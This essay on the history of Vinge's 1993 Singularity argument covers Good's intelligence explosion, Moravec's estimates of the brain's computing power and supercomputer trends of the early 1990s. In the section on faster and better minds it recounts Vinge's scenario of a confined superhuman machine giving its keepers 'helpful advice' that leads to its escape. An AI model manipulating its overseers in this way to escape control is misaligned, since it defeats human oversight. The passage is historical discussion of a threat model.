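# Vinge's Singularity and the 1990s dispute over hardware, design and complexity

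## The question and the machines of the early 1990s

The Singularity is the hypothetical arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which present ways of predicting the future would stop working. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and expected the event within thirty years. Others disputed the idea for much of the following decade. Many accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that a machine as intelligent as a person is possible, but they disagreed about what was preventing people from building one and what would follow once somebody did.

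Participants in the debate often conflated three questions. The first is how much computing power, measured in elementary operations per second, a machine needs to think as well as a person. The second is what design it needs, meaning the organisation, algorithms and knowledge that turn those operations into intelligent behaviour. The third is whether intelligence speeds its own growth, so that a machine able to do a researcher's work soon produces a better machine.

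Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. Someone could hold that the computers of 1992 were already fast enough but that nobody knew what to run on them. Someone else could expect faster chips to deliver human-level machines on schedule but expect nothing dramatic afterwards, because a laboratory with cleverer staff still has to wait for its experiments. People confused the questions because the steady improvement of hardware seemed to bear on all of them. It seemed that computers would become powerful enough, that researchers would use that power to find the design, and that the machines would then take over the designing.

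### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician Irving John Good had already made the argument for a runaway in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, he wrote, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

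The first link in this chain, that the machine could design a better successor, holds almost by definition. The later links also depend on how much better the successor is and how long it takes to design. Suppose each generation is twice as able as the one before and needs two years to design the next. Ability then grows quickly but at a constant rate. If each doubling of ability also halves the design time, the generations take two years, then one, then six months, and an endless series of them fits inside four years. If improvements become harder to find faster than the designers become more able, progress slows down. Good went from the first link to the explosion in a single sentence, without choosing among these cases. He also defined the machine by comparison with individual people, but large teams design computers, so a machine slightly better than any single engineer might still not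 outdo an industry.

Good defended the idea that progress would not stop at the human level. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine at all, it was "fairly probable" that doubling the money would buy ultraintelligence. He also addressed the objection, borrowed from a science-fiction story, that a machine might refuse to design its own replacement. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

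Good was undecided about how much computing power the machine would need. He thought computers' pulses would probably become a million times faster than the brain's, but the brain does an enormous number of things at once, so the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. However, he also thought a machine made of reliable parts might need far fewer operations than the brain, which must devote part of its activity to redundancy because neurons are unreliable. (Estimates of the brain's computing power were also disputed in the 1990s.) He favored a very large artificial neural network, which would learn from reward and punishment much as a child does and would handle ordinary language easily. He thought all this would more likely than not happen within the twentieth century. It did not, but his argument for an intelligence explosion did not depend on the date.

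The word "singularity" came from *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) memoir of his late friend. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their known form. The sentence is Ulam's summary, though later writers tend to treat it as von Neumann's own. Ulam did not date the conversation or record who said what, and the sentence does not mention intelligent machines. In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well, as 1/x does at zero. Near an "essential" singularity, the worst kind, the function does not even climb steadily towards infinity. If the two men meant the term strictly, which nobody can now establish, it suggests a breakdown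 of prediction more than limitless growth.

### Units, and a doubling

Texts from the 1990s use two units of computing power. MIPS means millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is any basic step, such as adding two whole numbers or fetching an item from memory. FLOP per second counts floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications of numbers with fractional parts, which make up the bulk of most scientific programs. There is no fixed conversion rate between the two units, because the work a single instruction does varies from machine to machine.

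In *Ultracomputers*, the computer engineer Gordon Bell (1992) gave rough figures for computing speed. Electronic calculators worked in thousands of FLOP per second, Cray's supercomputers in millions, and the latest supercomputers in billions, while the field was aiming for a trillion, or a "teraflop". Each level is three orders of magnitude, or a thousand times, faster than the last.

Manufacturers liked to quote a computer's theoretical peak speed, which can be found by arithmetic alone. Jack Dongarra (1993), in *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software*, calculated this peak for a Cray Y-MP. Each processor finishes an addition and a multiplication every six billionths of a second, which makes 333 million FLOP per second, and eight processors make 2,667 million. Dongarra compared the peak to a speed of light for the machine, because no program will exceed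 it. He listed it alongside the speeds that programs actually reached when solving systems of linear equations.

Moore's law supplied the trend. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. The law describes the number of components rather than speed, but speed rose too, because smaller transistors switch faster and engineers used the extra ones to do more at once. *The marketplace for high performance computers* (Strohmaier, 1999) plots the fastest machines of five decades against Moore's line.

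The Cray-1S of 1978 had a peak speed of 160 million FLOP per second. The NEC SX-3, which Bell called the fastest computer of 1992, had a peak of 22 billion, about 138 times as much. That is slightly more than seven doublings (2⁷ = 128) in fourteen years, or about one every two years. At that pace, a thousandfold gain (ten doublings, 2¹⁰ = 1,024) takes twenty years.

The choice of end point matters, though. Thinking Machines' CM-5, with a peak of 131 billion operations per second in 1993, gives a factor of 819 in fifteen years, or a doubling every nineteen months. At that rate, the next thousandfold gain takes under sixteen years. Anyone predicting a machine's arrival date from hardware alone had to choose a trend line like this, and changing the doubling time by a few months moved the date by years.

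### What the fastest machines could do

Two families of supercomputer competed in 1992. The traditional kind, from Cray and NEC, used a few very fast processors and cost about $30 million. The newer "massively parallel" kind connected hundreds or thousands of cheap microprocessors. A parallel machine led the first ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers. TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993* lists it as a CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose 1,024 processors reached 59.7 billion FLOP per second. TOP500's *CM-5/1024* records that the machine reached this speed on a system of 52,224 equations, and ran half as fast on a system a little under half that size.

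| Machine | Theoretical peak | Measured, 1,000 equations, tuned program | Measured, 100 equations, standard program | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1S | 160 | 110 | 27 | Dongarra |
| HP 9000/735 workstation | 198 | 107 | 41 | Dongarra |
| Cray Y-MP, 8 processors | 2,667 | 2,144 | 275 | Dongarra |
| Cray C90, 16 processors | 15,238 | 9,715 | 479 | Dongarra |
| NEC SX-3/44, 4 processors | 22,000 | 13,420 | – | Dongarra |
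| CM-5, 1,024 processors | 131,000 | 59,700 (on 52,224 equations) | – | TOP500 |

*All speeds in millions of FLOP per second.*

The distance between the columns is as instructive as the distance between the rows. On a small problem with an unaltered program, the big Cray C90 ran at about 3 per cent of its peak. Parallel machines had a further difficulty, which Bell expressed with a formula known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction F of a program can run in parallel on N processors, while the rest has to run one step after another, the share of the machine's power that does useful work is

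E = 1 / (F + N × (1 − F)).

With 1,000 processors and a program that is 99.9 per cent parallel, E is about one half. If the program is only 99 per cent parallel, E falls to 9 per cent. A count of operations per second therefore overstates what a parallel computer can do, unless nearly all of the task can be split into pieces. Bell had a stake in the question, because he had a bet with Danny Hillis, the co-founder of Thinking Machines, over whether traditional or massively parallel computers would be delivering more computing by 1995.

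Good had been sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, but clock speeds fell well short of that. The Cray-1S ran at 80 million pulses per second, and the fastest NEC machine in Dongarra's table for 1993 ran at 400 million. Supercomputer builders had turned to parallel processing for part of their speed, as Good had thought they would have to.

The Hewlett-Packard workstation in the table sat on one engineer's desk and was roughly as fast as a supercomputer from fifteen years earlier. An ordinary office PC with Intel's 486 chip was slower, at tens of MIPS.

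### What AI had to show

The CM-5, which led that first ranking in June 1993, came from Thinking Machines, a company that had set out to build a mind. Gary Taubes (1995) recounted in *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* that Hillis and his partners founded the firm in 1983 to make hardware for AI research. Their first model, the CM-1, had 64,000 very simple processors working in parallel to imitate the brain, and cost $5 million. Few AI laboratories could afford it and hardly anyone else wanted it. The firm sold seven, most of them with subsidies from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. The next model added floating-point hardware for scientists, and many of its first buyers worked mostly on that hardware and ignored the 64,000 processors. The company abandoned its original plan with the CM-5, which used standard microprocessors, and filed for bankruptcy protection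 in August 1994.

This history complicates any argument that starts from the fastest machine in the world. The CM-5 at the top of the ranking belonged to a nuclear-weapons laboratory. An AI group with a good workstation had roughly a five-hundredth of its measured speed, so the computing power anyone was using for AI was far below the most that existed.

The commercial boom in AI had also ended by 1992. During the 1980s companies had invested in expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. The best known, XCON, worked out the parts needed for customers' orders at Digital Equipment Corporation. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987, and firms learned that large sets of rules are expensive to maintain and fail on cases their writers did not foresee.

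Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units, had come back into favour but were still tiny. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a network with about 65,000 connections to read handwritten digits from American postal codes, which took three days on a workstation. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil described a special-purpose neural computer from Ricoh that processed 128 million connections per second, about a thousand times as many as software on a conventional PC. At that rate, a PC could have run LeCun's network on about two digits a second.

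Chess allowed the most direct comparison between machines and people. Good had valued chess programs because they shed light on AI without being too hard to write, and he suspected that much of what amateurs take for imagination in chess is routine to a master. The strongest program around 1990, Deep Thought, owed much of its strength to custom chips that let it examine more than half a million positions a second. It beat a grandmaster in tournament play in 1988 but lost both its games against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in October 1989. Its builders, by then at IBM, began work on a successor that would search many times faster.

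## Vinge's 1993 argument for a Singularity within thirty years

Vinge came to the idea through fiction. The first story he sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), was about artificially amplifying intelligence, and it ended by hinting at how radically that might change the world. He told the journalist Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that he first used the word "singularity" in his own sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In a 2001 account, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he said it had struck him there that once a human-equivalent intelligence existed, people would no longer provide the creative impetus, so the results would be in some sense unknowable. Both accounts are Vinge's own recollections from about twenty years after the panel.

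Vinge first published the idea in a 900-word column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his first "fling" at the subject. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Physicists call that centre a singularity because their equations stop giving usable answers there, so the comparison is about the failure of prediction, as Ulam's phrase may have been. Vinge kept to this meaning when Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired*, described a singularity as the point where a function goes infinite. Vinge answered that he chose the word because nobody can know what lies beyond.

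In 1983, Vinge based part of his case on a problem facing science-fiction writers. He wrote that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. This is evidence about what novelists can imagine, but only weak evidence about machines. In 1993, he gave a fuller argument and some dates for the Singularity.

Vinge presented his argument at VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center held in Ohio on 30 and 31 March 1993. According to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organisers wanted to discuss technologies for exploring space over the next thousand years. Vinge told them that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He distinguished his claim from that of von Neumann, who seemed to him to be thinking of ordinary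 technical progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

### The steps of the argument

Vinge did not number his premises, but his argument has five steps.

1. Computer hardware has improved along a steady curve for decades and will go on doing so.
2. Nobody will build a machine with human-level intelligence before hardware parity, the point at which a computer performs as many operations per second as a human brain.
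3. Finding the right software will take a lot of trial and error, so the first human-level machine will probably run on hardware well beyond parity.
4. Machines with greater than human intelligence will follow soon after.
5. Those machines will create still more intelligent ones, on shorter and shorter time scales.

To support the hardware trend, Vinge cited *Mind Children* (1988) by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also spoke at the symposium. Supercomputer speeds over the previous fifteen years are consistent with that trend. But Vinge did not argue that the trend would continue, and he described a future in which it levels off because engineers cannot automate the increasingly complex work of design.

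Vinge gave hardly any argument for the claim that human-level machines must wait for hardware to match the brain. Until then, he wrote, it was "probably foolish" to expect human-equivalent intelligence, so critics of thinking machines would have good press for a while yet. The disappointments of AI up to 1993 did not count against him, because on his view nobody had yet had a computer fast enough for a fair test. He allowed one exception, a machine that thinks like a person but more slowly. A computer with enough memory but only a thousandth of the brain's computing power could in principle run the same program, taking nearly three years to do a day's human thinking. Strictly, then, a machine needs to match the brain's computing power only to think at human speed. Vinge had imagined a slow mind like this in his novella *True Names* (1981), but he considered it far-fetched as a forecast.

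Vinge made a better case for the software lag. He thought the software would be tricky to write, with many false starts and much experimentation. The need to experiment also makes a slow mind impractical. Researchers who had to wait a thousand years to observe one year of a mind's development could not learn from their mistakes, so they need hardware with power to spare.

During the symposium's panel discussion, one speaker described how the work might go. This was apparently Vinge, since Moravec's reply credits him with the idea. The builders would set up the parts, run experiments and do more of what worked well, without entirely understanding the intermediate steps. They would not understand the finished creature, even if it were no more intelligent than they were, but parents do not understand their children either. Moravec agreed from his own experience. He said that in the 1970s roboticists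 wrote all their vision programs by hand, with a few settings to adjust at the end, and a program took an hour to process a scene. With about a hundred times the computing power, the best programs were ones that learned. An outer program kept adjusting several thousand settings until performance stopped improving. If robotics is a fair guide, fast hardware helps people develop software as well as run it.

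Vinge's argument implies, though he didn't say so, that the longer the software lags behind the hardware, the more abrupt its arrival would be. Suppose the software arrives ten years after hardware matches the brain, and computing power doubles every two years. The hardware is by then 32 times as powerful as a brain, so the first human-level program could think 32 times as fast as a person. (If the extra power comes from more processors instead of faster ones, Amdahl's law might limit the speedup, and the owners would instead have 32 human-level minds running side by side.) Vinge did expect the event to surprise people, perhaps even the researchers involved, who might believe they were only tweaking some parameters.

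Vinge gave little support for the next step, from human-level to superhuman machines. He wrote that if people could build a machine equal to a human, there was "little doubt" that they could build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards, and he told Kelly that this was "only a small leap" to imagine. The software lag already supports this claim if "more intelligent" means faster, but he gave no reason to think that a machine with a better kind of mind would be easier to build than the first human-level one.

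Vinge wrote that there seemed "no reason why" progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. This wording puts the burden of proof on doubters. Critics soon offered reasons, such as the time experiments take, and in 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, opened the idea to two weeks of debate on an email list. Vinge's positive argument for this runaway progress was an analogy with evolution.

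The forecast also depends on nobody stopping progress. Vinge thought it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets it first. This is plausible for small steps that are each worth taking on their own. He did not discuss whether rivals who feared the same outcome might agree to stop and check on one another.

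### Natural selection, imagination and simulation

Vinge wrote that animals can adapt to problems and even make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Natural selection tests every variation in the world itself. If a new poisonous berry spreads through a forest, a species comes to avoid it over many generations, as individuals that eat it die and those that happen to dislike it leave more offspring. A person who has seen one animal die can imagine eating the berry and decide against it. Vinge reckoned that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run "what if" trials on a model of the world in their heads. He concluded that machines running such trials at much higher speeds would bring a change as radical as the one that separates people from the lower animals.

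The analogy makes an accelerating history easy to picture, and it explains why Vinge expected more than a somewhat quicker version of ordinary progress. However, our ancestors gained a new ability, testing ideas without acting them out, while the machines Vinge described here would use that same ability faster. Greater speed may be enough to cause an enormous change, but the jump from animals to humans is poor evidence that it is, because that jump was not simply an increase in speed.

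Imagined trials are also only as good as the model behind them. A chess player can work out the consequences of a move exactly because the rules fully specify the game, but a chemist who does not know how fast a reaction runs has to measure it. Fast simulation should therefore help most in fields where people already understand the underlying rules, such as mathematics and much of circuit design, and least where they must first make observations or run experiments.

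### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive:

- researchers develop a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- a large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman entity;
- the connection between computers and people becomes so intimate that the users reasonably count as superhuman;
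- biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge saw the variety of routes as another reason for confidence, since if one failed, three would remain. But a lasting stall in hardware would hurt all four. Vinge said that the first three depend largely on better hardware. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), a reprint of the essay with later comments, he adds that the biological route does too, though indirectly. The second route is also much vaguer than the others. Vinge pointed to the speed and anarchy of the internet's growth and compared it to the biologist Lynn Margulis's picture of the biosphere as a data processor, but he did not explain what would make a network "wake up".

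Vinge called the routes that build on people "intelligence amplification", or IA. He thought IA was very likely a much easier way to reach superhumanity than pure AI, mainly because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". An AI researcher has to work out what a mind is and then build one from nothing, while someone improving a person's access to information can leave perception, language and common sense to the brain. Vinge thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He also saw "at least conjectural precedent" for IA in biology. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and Margulis had made what Vinge considered a strong case that partnership between organisms is the great driving force in evolution.

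Many of the projects he proposed were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit human-computer teams, because opening tournaments to computers had helped chess programs a lot. He later noted that Kasparov had since developed such matches, called "advanced chess". He also wanted decision-support software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it. He thought the internet was the furthest along. He suspected that computer systems would already have collapsed under their own complexity without the "group mind" of Usenet, the network of discussion groups where system administrators went for help.

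Vinge saw direct links to the brain as a longer-term prospect. He wrote that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise only pick items from a menu. At such low rates, the electrodes might not need precise placement because the brain would learn to use them. A connection to the optic nerve could carry about a million bits per second, but it would need an enormous web of exactly placed electrodes and detailed knowledge of how vision works. He therefore suggested giving animal embryos access to simulated neural structures while their brains were still forming.

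Intelligence amplification (IA) changes the argument in a way that Vinge did not spell out. The brain supplies most of the computing power and nearly all of the design, so this route need not wait for computer hardware to match the brain. It is less clear that IA leads to a runaway, because the human part of the team still thinks at the speed of neurons and will sooner or later be the slowest part. Vinge also did not say what separates a person with excellent tools from a superhuman being. In his own example, a PhD with a workstation beats every intelligence test, yet this pairing does not look much like the end of the human era.

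Vinge had hoped to find that intelligence amplification (IA) was clearly safer, but admitted that he could not. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a rather sinister elite. Vinge added that humans are shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, so a creature designed from scratch might be kinder.

### From 2005 to 2030

A prediction that something will happen "within thirty years" is awkward because each new speaker can repeat it with a later deadline. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the last thirty years. So Vinge gave calendar dates and wrote that he would be surprised if the event occurred before 2005 or after 2030. These dates do not quite match his thirty-year prediction, which expired in March 2023, thirty years after the talk.

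Vinge did not show how he derived these dates from the hardware curve. The nearest thing to a derivation is Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away, which most participants in a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines accepted. That puts parity between 2002 and 2032, and Vinge's window falls inside that range. But he also expected human-level machines to need hardware "substantially more powerful" than the brain. If "substantially" means ten times, and computing power doubles every 19 to 24 months, this requirement adds five to seven years, which moves the range for human-level AI to roughly 2007 to 2039. By his own premises, 2030 was somewhat early as an outer limit, unless IA led to the Singularity first.

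Vinge's confidence in the dates varied. In the *Wired* interview he said that the Singularity would happen within 50 years if his ideas were true, which allows for a date as late as the mid-2040s. In 2003 he commented that he still found the original window reasonable.

Besides the dates, Vinge made other predictions that an observer could check. He expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, until only a shrinking elite did truly productive work and the old predictions of technological unemployment finally came true. He also expected ideas to spread faster. When he began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 it seemed to him to take more like eighteen months, though he conceded that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

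The length of the transition is a separate question from its date. In 1993 Vinge wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman intelligence appeared. His later comments, in the reprint, distinguish a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. He thought a soft takeoff would be much easier to plan for. It would also be much harder to date, since a 25-year window means little for a transition that could last a century.

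### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind while arguing about safety. Eric Drexler, known for his book on nanotechnology, *Engines of Creation* (1986), had argued that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and examine their results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being confined to their own house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Over a few such years, he was sure, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. He called a human-like mind that simply runs faster "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be a mind of a higher kind, and he found it hard to say precisely what it would be like.

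To show that the difference matters, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. The expected answer is no, because a faster dog would only get through a dog's thoughts sooner. In the NASA paper he added in brackets that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the magazine version published later that year, omits this remark.

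The remark about rewiring exposes a gap in his argument. Faster hardware lets a computer run a mind faster, but researchers would still need to work out how to wire a better one. If the hardware trend holds and someone writes a human-level program, weak superhumanity follows with almost no further work, but strong superhumanity does not. Yet Vinge wrote that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, and his claim that existing models of the future must fail seems to depend on it too. A human mind running a million times faster than normal would be formidable, but people would at least know what kind of mind it was.

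Better hardware might be enough to produce some features of strong superhumanity. Vinge expected such minds to communicate at bandwidths far beyond speech, to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. Faster networks would supply the bandwidth, and any program is easy to copy. But merging two minds into one that works would require rewiring, not just better hardware.

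At the symposium, the panel's moderator, the physicist and science-fiction writer Geoffrey Landis, asked why machines that learn from the world should become smarter than people and not just faster. Moravec answered that if they are like us and faster, they are smarter. He said that a person with enough paper and sharp pencils can tackle a problem of almost any size but has limited time, and a faster mind gets more done in the same time. Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality, added that intelligence tests reward speed. Landis objected that people admire Einstein for discovering relativity and would still admire him if it had taken fifty years. Moravec replied that Einstein had found the right idea among a vast number of possibilities, and that machines could find even clever algorithms by searching, as long as they had a criterion for what to look for.

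Moravec's answer does help Vinge, because people, unlike dogs, write down what they learn and build on it. They got from the first writing to the computer in about 5,000 years with much the same brains throughout. A mind running at a million times human speed could do 5,000 years of thinking in under two days. A weakly superhuman mind might therefore spend its first week working out how to build a strongly superhuman one. This is the most natural way to close the gap, and it fits Vinge's claim that the machines would create their own successors. But it assumes that a mind can design a better one by thinking and searching, without long waits for experiments.

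It also assumes that the searcher can recognise a better mind when it finds one. A member of the audience doubted this, saying people can no more conceive of a greater intelligence than a rose bush can understand the deer that is eating it. Moravec thought a practical test would do, such as winning at chess or succeeding in business. Such tests can show that one machine outperforms another without anyone understanding why, but only on tasks where somebody has already defined success.

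## The case that computing power is the bottleneck

Vinge assumed that a human-level machine would require faster hardware. Moravec, whose book he cited, had been arguing this since the 1970s, when he was a student at Stanford trying to get a mainframe to see in stereo. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that the computer was far too slow to do even that in real time, let alone do the work of a whole nervous system. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought instead that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

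### A shortfall of a million

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, estimated how far computers fell short of the brain. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as a picture of a million points, renewed ten times a second. He estimated that the visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one simple operation, such as detecting edges. On that basis, the visual system performs a thousand operations on each picture, or 10,000 a second. A PDP-10, the usual mainframe in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to perform one such operation, which made the visual system 1.6 million times faster. Moravec divided this by about ten, because a program can skip parts of the picture, which made human vision equal to about 100,000 PDP-10s. A cruder calculation for the whole brain, with 40 billion neurons that each switch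 on or off once a millisecond, gave about a million PDP-10s.

He compared AI to the early attempts at powered flight. An engineer with a weak engine has to get the wings almost perfect before anything leaves the ground, while one with a strong engine can fly something crude and improve it from experience. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly." He claimed that AI researchers, like the engineer with the weak engine, lacked the computing power to run the brute-force methods they already knew for most of their problems, so they were looking for shortcuts that might not exist. He was also encouraged that octopuses, birds and mammals had evolved clever behaviour separately, which suggested that intelligence is not so hard to produce.

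Moravec expected the missing computing power to arrive within ten years. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years, and he thought microprocessors would make it fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. By 1986, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million PDP-10s, at a dollar each. By his own later figures, a computer about as fast as a PDP-10 (one MIPS) still cost $1,000 in 1990, about a thousand times his forecast for 1986.

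McCarthy's computer files contain an unsigned reply from the same month, *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence"* (1976). The reply says there is no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and it calls the claim about brute-force methods "simply false". It also uses Moravec's own arithmetic to argue that if he knew a brute-force solution to vision, he could have demonstrated it on a single picture. At 160 seconds an operation, a thousand operations on one picture would take 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

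This is a good objection to the idea that known methods needed only faster machines to succeed. It is weaker against Moravec's other reason for wanting faster machines, which was that they would let researchers find better methods by experiment. Refining a program is hard when each attempt takes two days, and his later case depends mostly on this point.

### From the retina to the brain

In the mid-1980s Moravec made a more careful estimate from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it unusually well, and robot-vision programs already did something like its main job. (The grant-maker Open Philanthropy later listed this approach, as the "functional method", among four ways of estimating the brain's computing power.) Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, gave the calculation in its later form. The retina signals edges and movement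 at about a million points of the image, about ten times a second. A robot program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Matching the retina therefore takes

100 instructions × 1,000,000 points × 10 times a second = 1,000 MIPS,

or a billion instructions a second. Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size, matching all of it takes

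1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS,

or 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec had started from the same billion operations for the retina but arrived at only ten trillion (10¹³) for the brain. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) equated the latter figure to ten thousand Cray-2 supercomputers. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how he scaled from the retina to the brain. By his own account, he scaled by the number of neurons in 1988 and switched to volume in the 1990s because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

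That account does not quite fit his numbers. In 1998 he gave the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, but the 1988 total requires a ratio of 10,000. The volume ratio is also imprecise. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which gives it a volume of at most a twentieth of a cubic centimetre. The brain is only 30,000 times as large as that upper limit. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* quotes another version in which he compared weights and got 75,000. A factor of three hardly matters in an estimate meant only to give the right order of magnitude, but the choice between counting neurons and measuring volume changes the answer a hundredfold.

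The 1998 figure allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was assuming very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. The figure also excludes the computing power needed for training. He expected manufacturers to train their programs on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, then copy the results into every robot they sold.

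### When the hardware would arrive

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that the date depended on the price of computing power. He put the largest supercomputers at a few million MIPS, already within a factor of a hundred of the brain, and expected their successors a decade later to have more than enough power. But he doubted that anyone would devote a $20 million machine to imitating one person when millions of real people were available. He therefore looked at when a computer costing about $1,000 would reach 100 million MIPS, which he predicted would happen in the 2020s.

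A personal computer of 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS and still had to become a million times faster, which would take twenty doublings. Moravec estimated that computing power had doubled every two years until about 1980, every eighteen months in the 1980s and about every twelve months in the late 1990s. At those rates, twenty doublings would end in 2037, 2027 or 2017, so his forecast required a rate between the two faster ones. He doubted engineers who predicted the end of progress in chips. Engineers had published similar predictions in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip measured three micrometres, and progress had then sped up.

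In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to reach ten trillion operations a second before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to catch up by 2030. Ten years later his target was ten times higher, but the date for the personal computer had hardly moved, because prices had fallen faster in the meantime. Even large errors about the brain therefore do little damage to his argument. A tenfold error is a little over three doublings, which shifts the date by only three to seven years. An error about the trend is far more serious, as his 1976 forecast had shown.

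Moravec thought that chess supported his estimate. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, the successor to Deep Thought, beat Kasparov while examining 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain were a hundred times more powerful than Moravec estimated, Kasparov would have been using a 3,000th of his brainpower, which seems just as plausible because chess is so unlike anything the brain evolved to do. The match is therefore only weak evidence against a much lower estimate, and it doesn't rule out a higher one or make it less likely.

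### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec also had to explain why AI had advanced so little while computers advanced so much. He estimated that general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but that the power available to each AI program stayed at about one MIPS. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) attributed this to AI researchers using less and less expensive machines: $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations at the end of that decade. Computers became cheaper about as fast as research groups became poorer or more numerous, so the field gained many more machines of the same speed.

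He called one MIPS "barely insect power", but his own conversion puts it even lower. At 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, one MIPS matches 1,000 neurons, which he had written in 1976 were enough for slugs and worms. A housefly has about 100,000 neurons, equivalent to 100 MIPS. On these numbers, researchers had spent three decades trying to produce human intelligence on computers with a hundredth of a housefly's computing power, and even the cleverest programs could not have made up the difference.

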